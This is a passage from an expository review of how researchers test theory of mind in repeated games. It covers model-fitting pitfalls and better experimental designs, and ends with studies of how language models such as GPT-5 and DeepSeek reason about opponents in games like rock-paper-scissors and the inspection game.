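Fitting one set of parameters to everybody causes a different error. Suppose no seeker learns, but half of them look left 70 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent. The best single forecast for the whole group is 50 per cent. A model in which people repeat their earlier choices will beat that forecast, because a seeker's earlier choices reveal which half she belongs to. *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias* (Wilcox, 2006) showed that pooling players who differ can strongly favour reinforcement learning over belief learning. Pooling could also distort tests of theory of mind, since influence learning and 1-ToM use the player's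 own past moves too. The competitive versions predict that she will move away from her earlier choices, so pooling would count against them and help the cooperative versions.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009) left much of the work on fitting learning models out of their review, *Learning and Equilibrium*, partly because of the findings of Salmon and Wilcox. Theory of mind researchers have mostly continued to fit models, usually to one player at a time, and have added checks.

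### What the checks can show

Model recovery, which Buergi and colleagues used on CHASE, is a routine version of Salmon's exercise. Suppose the selection procedure picks 1-ToM for 90 of 100 simulated 1-ToM players, and also for 30 of 100 simulated players who only track sequences. If the two kinds are equally common among real people, the probability that someone labelled 1-ToM is a 1-ToM player is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If only one person in five is a 1-ToM player, the probability falls to 0.43. The simulated players also need to be as noisy as real ones, or the procedure will look more accurate than it is.

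CHASE passed its recovery test, but such a test covers only the models included in it. A player who follows some other rule will get the label of the closest included model, perhaps with high confidence.

Parameter recovery tests whether fitting a model to simulated data returns the parameter values used in the simulation. The influence weight κ passed this test in the lesion study, but this shows only that κ measures something stable, which could be a reluctance to work twice in a row.

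Testing a model on choices that were not used to fit it guards against models that fit well only because they are flexible, but it guards less well against models that give the wrong explanation. A habit that shaped the first 70 rounds will also shape the last 30, so a model that attributes the habit to reasoning will predict both. The test is much harder to pass when the held-out choices were made against a different opponent or in a different game, where habits and beliefs should lead to different choices.

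Finally, researchers can simulate play with the fitted models and compare it with people's behaviour. This can rule out a model even if it scores well. In Buergi and colleagues' simulations, every rival of CHASE failed to adapt over a block the way people did. This test can't choose between models that both reproduce the pattern, and the researcher decides which patterns to look for.

### Opponents from the winning family

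Experimenters use programs as opponents because they know exactly how a program chooses. They often take the program from the same family of models they are testing. Hsieh and colleagues' employer was an influence learner, and influence learning came out ahead in the model comparison, though by little more than a point. The hiders in *The Social Bayesian Brain* were k-ToM players, and k-ToM models won the comparison in hide-and-seek. Buergi and colleagues' programs were CHASE players without belief updating, and CHASE won the comparison.

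Such a program has the very weakness that the next player up in its family exploits. The fit will therefore assign that player's depth of thought to anyone who finds the weakness, even by trial and error. A player who never finds it will look shallow, even if she reasons deeply about some other kind of opponent.

The programmed opponents can't explain every result. The casino version of hide-and-seek used the same programs, but models without theory of mind described players best there, so the programs alone can't have determined which model won. Philippe and colleagues' program was a pattern learner, yet a model with theory of mind still best described the people who played against it. In Hampton's experiment, people played each other rather than programs, but the margin between the models was narrow. The obvious remedy, which none of these experiments tried, is to have everyone play opponents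 from several families and see whether the same model wins against all of them.

### The bottom level decides the rest

The choice of level 0 changes the level that a researcher assigns to a player, just as it changed the seeker's best response in hide-and-seek. Suppose a woman has just played paper and beaten a man's rock. The table shows what she should play next at each level, under three assumptions about level 0.

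| Assumed level-0 player | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats own last move | Paper | Paper | Rock | Rock |
| Plays what beats the opponent's last move | Paper | Rock | Rock | Scissors |
| Stays after a win, and after a loss plays what beats own last move | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper |

If she plays scissors, she is a level-4 player under the first assumption, a level-3 player under the second, and a level-1 player under the third.

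Switching from the first assumption to the second only relabels the players, because each level in the second row behaves like the next level up in the first. The third assumption produces a different set of players. If people start from the third assumption and a researcher fits a model based on the first, the fitting procedure will still assign everyone a level, but those levels will mean little.

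To guard against this, a researcher could refit the whole hierarchy under each plausible assumption about level 0 and report only the conclusions that hold under all of them. Comparisons of the same person under two descriptions of a game should hold more often than estimates of her depth of reasoning, since the same level 0 assumption applies to both descriptions.

### Three hundred rounds between people

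If people can win by spotting regularities in each other's moves, there is less for theory of mind to explain. *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (Brockbank and Vul, 2020) looked for such wins in 58 pairs of students, with each pair playing 300 rounds. Random play would leave two players about 11 wins apart on average. The pairs finished 19 apart, and the difference from chance remained when Brockbank and Vul dropped the most lopsided 30 per cent.

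The winners seem to have profited from stable tendencies rather than short-lived patterns. Wins from short-lived patterns should have come in runs that ended when the loser caught on, but winning one round was almost no help in predicting the next. In simulations, a streak of 15 wins and another of 15 losses could be detected in a single pair more than half the time.

The students had many tendencies that an opponent could exploit. Their moves depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, and most of all on the previous result combined with the direction in which they had last moved. Brockbank and Vul calculated that an ideal opponent who knew only how often a student played rock, paper and scissors would have won by more than the real winners did, and one who knew the complex patterns would have won by far more.

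These calculations overstate how exploitable the complex patterns are, because the same 300 moves are used both to find each pattern and to score it. A player who chose at random for 300 rounds would seem exploitable by about 15 wins from her move frequencies alone, and by about 44 if her moves were split by the nine combinations of both players' last moves. Some of the complexity in the students' play is therefore probably chance, which no opponent can exploit.

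In their 2021 reanalysis of the same games, Brockbank and Vul tested which tendencies predicted how far apart the two players in a pair finished. After correcting for the overlap between simple and complex patterns, they found only two. One was a preference for certain transitions, such as switching to whatever beats one's own last move (coefficient 0.19). The other was responding in a regular way to the partner's last move (0.45).

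To exploit a partner who responds to her last move, a player has to predict his next move from that move. A first-order player assumes that he has seen her move and wants to beat it. A pattern learner counts what he has done after each of her moves, without assuming anything about what he wants. The finding that players exploit such partners is therefore consistent with both models.

The counting method can run short of examples. With nine combinations of last moves, 300 rounds give about 33 examples of each. Looking two rounds back gives 81 combinations and fewer than four examples of each. Most of Buergi and colleagues' participants adapted within blocks of 40 rounds. A player who counts every combination could not adapt that quickly, but one who tries a few simple rules, such as copying the opponent, could.

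When a bot is programmed to follow a pattern, researchers know the pattern did not arise by chance. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) had people play bots with fixed patterns in one experiment and bots that exploited the person's own patterns in another. People noticed and used regular transitions from one move to the next, and changed their own transitions when a bot was exploiting them, but they did poorly with anything more complex. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, also by Brockbank and Vul, describes how hard it is to play against the second kind of bot. Each person played 300 rounds against one of eight such bots and could avoid losing only by recognising how their own moves were predictable.

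This may count against theory of mind, since the purpose of second-order reasoning is to see oneself as the opponent does. The evidence is limited, though, because the bots come from the same list of patterns that the analysis then tests. The shared-family problem therefore applies here too, this time in favour of pattern learning. The bots' patterns also serve no purpose that a player could work out by asking what a sensible opponent would want.

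### Learning a partner's strategy

Another alternative to theory of mind, besides sequence counting, is that a player could learn which whole strategy her partner is following. *A Generalized Approach to Belief Learning in Repeated Games* (Ioannou and Romero, 2014) builds models of this kind from finite automata, simple machines that move between a few internal states according to what the other player does and make a fixed choice in each state. Tit-for-tat is an automaton with two states, "cooperate" and "defect", which moves to whichever one matches the partner's last choice. In a game with two options, there are 26 different automata with one or two states.

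Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a player cooperates twice, defects once and cooperates again, while her partner cooperates three times and then defects. His moves rule out an automaton that always cooperates, but they fit both tit-for-tat and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. In the next round tit-for-tat will cooperate, because she has just done so, and grim trigger will defect. After seeing his move she will know much better which strategy she faces.

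A player who learns like this can plan. With the same payoffs as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, she expects 10 · 3 = 30 from ten rounds of cooperation with a tit-for-tat player who is about to cooperate, and 5 + 9 = 14 from ten rounds of defection. So she gives up the 5 she could get by defecting now, because of how her partner would respond. Her choices look like those of a strategic teacher, although her model of her partner contains no beliefs or goals.

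Ioannou and Romero compared models that learn about strategies with ordinary models that learn about single moves, using data from people who played the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes, the stag hunt and chicken. Each model did substantially better when it learned about strategies. They didn't test a model with theory of mind, so their comparison doesn't show whether one would do better than strategy learning. It does show that some adaptive models without theory of mind do better than fictitious play and reinforcement learning over single moves, which most studies of theory of mind use for comparison.

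### Asking players and timing them

Because choices are this ambiguous, other evidence is worth collecting, such as players' stated beliefs about what their opponents will do. Nyarko and Schotter, in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, found that these beliefs help to predict even the changes in a player's choices from one round to the next. But players can form such beliefs by extrapolating from past moves, so the beliefs are more informative about theory of mind when payoffs change from game to game.

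Hedden and Zhang (2002), in *What Do You Think I Think You Think?*, used games of this sort. A participant decides whether to stop at A or go on to B, the opponent decides whether to stop at B or go on to C, and the participant decides whether to stop at C or go on to D. With payoffs like the following, the right first move depends on how far ahead the opponent looks:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
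| Participant earns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Opponent earns | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A short-sighted opponent sees that he earns 3 at C and only 2 at B, so he moves to C. The participant then moves to D and earns 4. An opponent who looks further ahead realises that she will leave C for D, where he earns only 1, so he stops at B and she earns 2. She should have stopped at A against this second opponent.

Hedden and Zhang asked participants to predict the opponent's move before making their own. Participants generally began by expecting a short-sighted opponent, and those who faced one who looked ahead gradually changed their predictions. Even expecting a short-sighted opponent takes first-order theory of mind, because the participant must read his payoffs and assume he wants to earn more. The change in predictions is evidence of second-order theory of mind, but a participant could also learn from experience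 that opponents tend to stop when she would want to go on from C.

The short-sighted default may be partly due to how hard these games are to follow. Qu, Doshi and Goodie's *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* cites evidence that people reason more deeply when the game is competitive and therefore simpler to represent.

Researchers can also ask players to explain their choices. In response to his own simulations, Salmon (2004) gathered this kind of evidence in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, sorting players' interview answers into 17 kinds of rule. One was to choose an option that had done badly in the past, since nobody would expect it. This rule depends on the opponent's expectations, which reinforcement learning models do not represent. The results also supported the idea that people change their rule as they go, which puts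 models that give each player one rule for the whole game at a disadvantage. However, players may invent reasons after the fact.

Response times seem a cleaner measure than choices, because thinking through more steps should take longer. The students in Brockbank and Vul's study took 1.2 seconds per choice on average, which leaves little time for a long chain of "he thinks that I think". Their 2021 paper also cites a finding that people respond faster after a loss than after a win. That fits a quick switch after a loss better than it fits rethinking what the opponent is doing.

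The most direct support for depth of reasoning is the small increase in response time that Buergi and colleagues found when their model put a player at a higher level. But people also respond slowly when two options seem almost equally good. In CHASE, each step of reasoning adds noise to the forecast of the opponent and brings the values of the options closer together. A player could therefore take longer at higher levels because the options are closer in value, even if the extra step took no time.

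### Same moves, different knowledge

A better experiment would use the logic of the false-belief task, keeping the moves the same and changing only what the opponent has seen. In a game of hide-and-seek, the seeker follows a list for ten rounds, looking left seven times and then right three times. The hider sees where she looked in each of the first seven rounds. He then enters his choices for rounds 8 to 10 all at once, so her last three moves can't affect them. The seeker sees all his choices. Before round 11, half of the hiders find out where the seeker looked in rounds 8 to 10, and each seeker knows whether hers did. In round 11, she chooses for herself where to look.

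Reinforcement learners, fictitious players and sequence counters have the same evidence in both groups, so on average they should make the same choices in each. A 1-ToM player should choose differently between the groups because she considers what the hider saw. If she believes the hider is a 0-ToM player with σ = 0.1 and λ = 5, she reasons that a hider who saw all ten moves expects her on the left with probability 0.51, and that one who saw only the first seven expects her there with probability about 0.8.

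The experimenter can vary the hider's goal in the same way, by announcing before round 11 that some hiders will now score for being found. This draws on the advantage in new games that Kimbrough and colleagues claim for players who attribute preferences. With λ = 5 for the seeker as well, the probabilities that she looks right in round 11 are:

| What the seeker knows about the hider | 1-ToM seeker | Seeker who only tracks moves and payoffs |
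|---|---|---|
| Saw all ten moves, wants to avoid her | 0.57 | The same in all four rows |
| Saw the first seven, wants to avoid her | 0.99 | |
| Saw all ten, wants to be found | 0.43 | |
| Saw the first seven, wants to be found | 0.01 | |

The hider should be a person, or a program from outside the model families being tested. The choice of level 0 matters less than usual. If the seeker expects a hider who stays after a win and shifts after a loss, the first two rows differ even more. If she expects a hider who weighs all rounds equally, the rows hardly differ, because seven lefts outweigh three rights, but a longer run of unseen moves would make them differ again.

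Real players' choices would be much noisier than those in the table. If the true rates in two groups were 55 and 65 per cent, researchers would need about 370 seekers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each seeker can also supply only one clean choice, because after a few repetitions a pattern learner could learn what hiders tend to do when they have missed some rounds.

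## Do language models use theory of mind in repeated games?

Researchers now run these games with language models, programs such as GPT-5 that reply to written prompts. Earlier tests of theory of mind in these models mostly used stories like the false-belief task. Sohail and colleagues cite studies in which models matched or beat people on such stories, and others in which small changes to a story made the models fail. Even a model that answers every story question correctly may not use information about others when it has to act. In a repeated game, it has to predict the other player's moves, choose its own accordingly and adjust when the other player reacts.

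### Knowing the move but not using it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most tests of theory of mind in language models are broken because they measure only whether a model can predict others' behaviour. They call this ability literal theory of mind, and call adapting one's own choices to the other player functional theory of mind. A test of prediction is usually enough for people, because someone who knows what an opponent will do normally acts on it. Riemer and colleagues found that language models may not act on their predictions.

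In the simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. Regret is the average gap per round between what a player earned and what the best reply would have earned. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so choosing at random gives a regret of 1. The open model Mixtral 8x7B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97 per cent of the time. Acting on its predictions would have given it a regret of 0.05, but its actual regret was 0.54. Llama 2 70B predicted equally well but had a regret of 0.97, about the same as choosing at random. A simple learner that kept a table of payoffs had a regret of 0.08.

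Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when the prompt stated the opponent's actual next move. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, had a much lower regret of 0.07. Oddly, it predicted the opponent's move correctly only 64 per cent of the time when asked separately. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, whose moves depended on the model's own, its regret rose to 0.91.

Riemer and colleagues say that functional theory of mind doesn't require an explicit model of the other player's mind. A fictitious player would pass the test against the constant opponent after a round or two. So a model that fails isn't using something it can predict, and passing shows only that a model adapts.

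### Working, shirking and predicting first

Sohail and colleagues tested four language models in the inspection game, against the same influence-learning employer that their 67 human participants faced. They ran 49 to 100 copies of each model for 150 rounds. They asked some copies only to choose whether to work, and others to predict the employer's move first and then choose the best reply. They asked GPT-5 only to choose, because it already reasons before it answers.

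The table gives average earnings per round, out of a maximum of 50, and the learning rule that best predicted the choices. The last two columns show how often each group worked and how often simulated players following that rule worked.

| Player | Earnings | Best-fitting rule | Worked (%) | Simulated players worked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | Influence learning | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence learning | 34 | 32 |
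| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reinforcement learning | 5 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 27.8 | Influence learning | 47 | 44 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reinforcement learning | 1 | 66 |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 25.1 | Fictitious play | 40 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | None beat a fixed mixture | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 22.4 | Influence learning | 23 | 26 |

An employee who chooses by coin toss earns 25 on average, whatever the employer does. People, GPT-5 and the GPT-4.1 copies that predicted first earned slightly more, and neither GPT-5 nor those GPT-4.1 copies differed reliably from people. With the plain prompt, the other three models earned far less than 25.

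DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 did badly because they almost always shirked, even though the employer inspected them in more than 60 per cent of rounds. Reinforcement learning fitted their choices best, but the label is misleading because a reinforcement learner would have learned that shirking earned low payoffs. The simulated reinforcement learners worked in more than half of the rounds.

Predicting the employer's move before choosing their own raised the earnings of all three models that did so. They then chose the reply that matched their prediction, so their earnings depended largely on how well they predicted. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance and DeepSeek about as well as chance. Gemini did reliably worse than chance, so it would have earned more by choosing the opposite reply. Influence learning still described Gemini best, so following that rule does not guarantee good earnings.

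GPT-5 earned about as much as people, but its choices were more regular. Per choice, the advantage of influence learning over a fixed mixture was roughly thirteen times as large for GPT-5 as for people. GPT-5 switched between working and shirking in 53 per cent of rounds, compared with about 45 per cent expected by chance, so it alternated as an influence learner should. People as a group switched about as often as expected by chance. However, simulated players using the fitted rule switched in only 43 per cent of rounds, so the rule can't fully explain how often GPT-5 alternated. A simple tendency to avoid repeating a choice might account for some of the difference.

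Unlike a sample of people, copies of one model under one prompt play almost identically, and the estimated variation between them was close to zero. Sohail and colleagues therefore could not properly test whether copies with a higher influence weight κ earned more, as people with a higher κ did. The models also had the last ten rounds listed in the prompt and no time limit, while people had to remember those rounds and choose within four seconds.

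### GPT-5 against three levels of reasoning

Sohail and colleagues had language models play rock-paper-scissors against the CHASE programs that stay at level 0, 1 or 2. They renamed the moves J, Q and Z because language models tend to favour some of the usual names. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every program. With each extra program level, GPT-5's score rose by about 0.06 points per round, while people's scores fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek to predict first halved the decline in its score but didn't raise its overall score.

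Against all three programs, GPT-5 played one level above its opponent more often than at any other level. People did this only against the level-0 program. The estimated maximum level, K, was 3 for 93 per cent of the GPT-5 players and 43 per cent of the people. The gap would probably be smaller with people like those in Buergi and colleagues' study, most of whom had a K of 3.

CHASE described people and DeepSeek best, except that fictitious play described DeepSeek best when DeepSeek predicted first. ToMk ranked first for GPT-5 only because of the penalty for extra parameters, since CHASE has five parameters and ToMk has three. Without the penalty, the two models fitted GPT-5 equally well.

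GPT-5's results do not show that it can notice a change of opponent. Each copy faced only one program for 40 rounds, while the people faced all three programs in a row. The researchers combined three copies into one "player" before fitting the models.

GPT-5 might also have won without considering levels. Its prompt listed the recent moves, so it could have beaten the level-2 program by copying that program's most frequent move. This could explain a high score against level 2, but not why GPT-5 scored lower against the simpler programs.

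### Does history help for the right reason?

In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked why models improve when they see past rounds. They had fifty copies of a model simultaneously decide whether to join a public project. A copy that joins earns its private value, plus an amount β for every participant, minus a cost that changes each round. A copy that stays out earns nothing.

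If β is 0.75, the cost is 42.49 and a copy's private value is 20, the copy gains only if at least 30 of the fifty join, so it has to predict what the others will do. When β is 0.25, the others matter much less. In equilibrium, the number who join depends only on the current cost. Liu and colleagues used the same six costs in different orders, so that the costs rose or fell steadily in some runs and jumped between high and low in others. The order shouldn't matter if the copies reason about each other, but if they extend trends, they should do better when the costs change steadily.

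Liu and colleagues measured the typical gap between the number of GPT-5 copies that joined and the equilibrium number. At β = 0.25 with rising costs, three rounds of history reduced the gap from 6.2 participants to 0.8. At β = 0.75, with costs jumping from the extremes towards the middle, it fell only from 18.7 to 14.2. Qwen3-Plus showed similar trends but was further from equilibrium. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models extend statistical patterns and do little recursive reasoning.

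The evidence for this is mixed. History also helped when costs jumped outwards from the middle, with the gap at β = 0.25 falling from 17.2 to 3.3. The comparison between orders is unreliable too. Without history, a copy has no information about the order of the costs, yet the gap at β = 0.25 still ranged from 6 to 17 across orders. Each condition seems to have been run only once, for six rounds, so chance may account for some of these differences.

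A player with theory of mind would not necessarily ignore history, either. Past costs are irrelevant only if everyone plays the equilibrium and expects the others to. Without history, the GPT-5 copies expected too many participants at high costs and too few at low costs. A player who understood this about the others would use past rounds to predict them, just as a sophisticated player in the beauty contest names a number above zero because she expects others to.

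### Writing down hypotheses about the opponent

Some researchers try to supply the missing step by adding an explicit model of the opponent. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, do this with a framework called Reflective Hypothetical Mind. The language model writes hypotheses about the opponent, such as "the opponent counters my previous move", and uses the three best to predict the next move. Each hypothesis has a score V, updated by

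V ← V + 0.3 · (r − V)

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The framework trusts a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. If V starts at 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row. A single error then brings any hypothesis back below the threshold, since even a V of 1 falls to 0.4. A hypothesis that is right 80 per cent of the time has an average score of 0.6, so the framework suits opponents that follow a fixed rule better than noisy ones. CHASE handles noise more gracefully because it weighs all the levels by their probabilities.

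The framework also compares each past choice with the best reply to the opponent's move and changes strategy when results are poor. Liu, Zhang and Wen added this step because good predictions alone can lead to bad play. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 6 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. An earlier version, Hypothetical Mind, chose its best reply to the predicted move without considering, as a strategic teacher would, how that choice would affect the opponent's later moves. It therefore defected against tit-for-tat, and both players kept defecting.

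The new version returned to cooperation, but the published regret formula can't explain why. Defecting is the best reply to either move, so the formula always gives defection zero regret and cooperation positive regret. The improvement more likely came from the step that abandons strategies with poor results, or from how the language model interpreted the game.

Liu, Zhang and Wen tested the framework with GPT-4o in four games, with five runs of each. It did best in rock-paper-scissors, in a game of dividing troops between battlefields, and against most opponents in the battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o without the framework did about as well. Most of the opponents followed fixed scripts, such as always playing rock or cycling through the moves. The others were language models with a cooperative or human-like personality. None of the opponents was a program that reasons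 about its opponent's beliefs.

### Newer models

Sohail and colleagues tested language models between August and October 2025, and newer models have since replaced those. *Beyond Successful Play* tests GPT-5.4 and other recent models in 50-round games of hide-and-seek against k-ToM programs, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. With one prompt, the model only had to make a choice. With another, it had to name the opponent's strategy, predict the opponent's next move and work out the best reply before choosing.

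The longer prompt raised GPT-5.4's score as a hider against 2-ToM by 9 points per game, or between four and five extra wins. It had no clear effect on GPT-5.4 as a seeker, or on Qwen3.6 in either role. Predicting first therefore does not reliably help, although it helped all three models that Sohail and colleagues tried it with. GPT-5.4 played these games with its reasoning switched off, so the longer prompt may have helped by making it think before choosing.

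The researchers also tested GPT-5.4's predictions directly, with moderate reasoning, by showing it recorded games. When the prompt contained the k-ToM rules, GPT-5.4's probabilities were within 0.001 of the exact value for 96 per cent of 54 decisions. Without the rules, it had to infer the opponent's belief from the game so far, and its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 per cent. That guess is hard to beat because the opponent's beliefs were usually close to one half, but even a small error about such a belief can lead to the wrong reply.

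When the researchers put the opponent's true belief in the prompt, GPT-5.4 chose the better option in 52 of 54 decisions, compared with 36 when it used its own estimate. The decisions came from only six games, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large. GPT-5.4 seems able to act on a belief it is given but much less able to work one out. Llama 3 had the opposite problem in Riemer and colleagues' experiment, where it often failed to use the opponent's next move even when the prompt stated it.

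A language model that plays better doesn't necessarily infer its opponent's beliefs better. The researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on good choices against 2-ToM, and its scores rose in both roles, but its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were still less accurate than a constant guess. The same may be true of GPT-5 in the inspection game. Influence learning fitted its choices, but nobody tested whether it could infer what the employer expected.

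Results from other 2026 studies depend heavily on the model and its set-up. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that locally run models stay at one level of reasoning, which depends on the model's size, but that GPT-5 played at different levels against different programs. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language models playing poker built detailed models of their opponents only when they had a lasting memory. Agents without one could not use what they had seen in earlier hands, and they stayed at the lowest level in every run. Sohail and colleagues' experiments, which gave models ten rounds of history, may therefore understate what a model can learn about an opponent in a longer game.

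Results from direct contests are harder to interpret. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 in 118 of 200 poker matches but lost to it in most of the board games where looking ahead helps. A poker player benefits from reading an opponent, but also from calculating odds and betting well, so a win doesn't show which of these the winner did better.

Language models would be good subjects for an experiment that changes only what the opponent has seen, because a researcher can restart them from the same history as often as needed, whereas a person can make only one clean choice. *Beyond Successful Play* comes close to this experiment by comparing GPT-5.4's choices when the prompt contains the opponent's true beliefs with its choices when those beliefs are shuffled. GPT-5.4 chose better with the true beliefs. A harder test would tell the model only which rounds the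 opponent saw, so that it had to infer what the opponent now expects.
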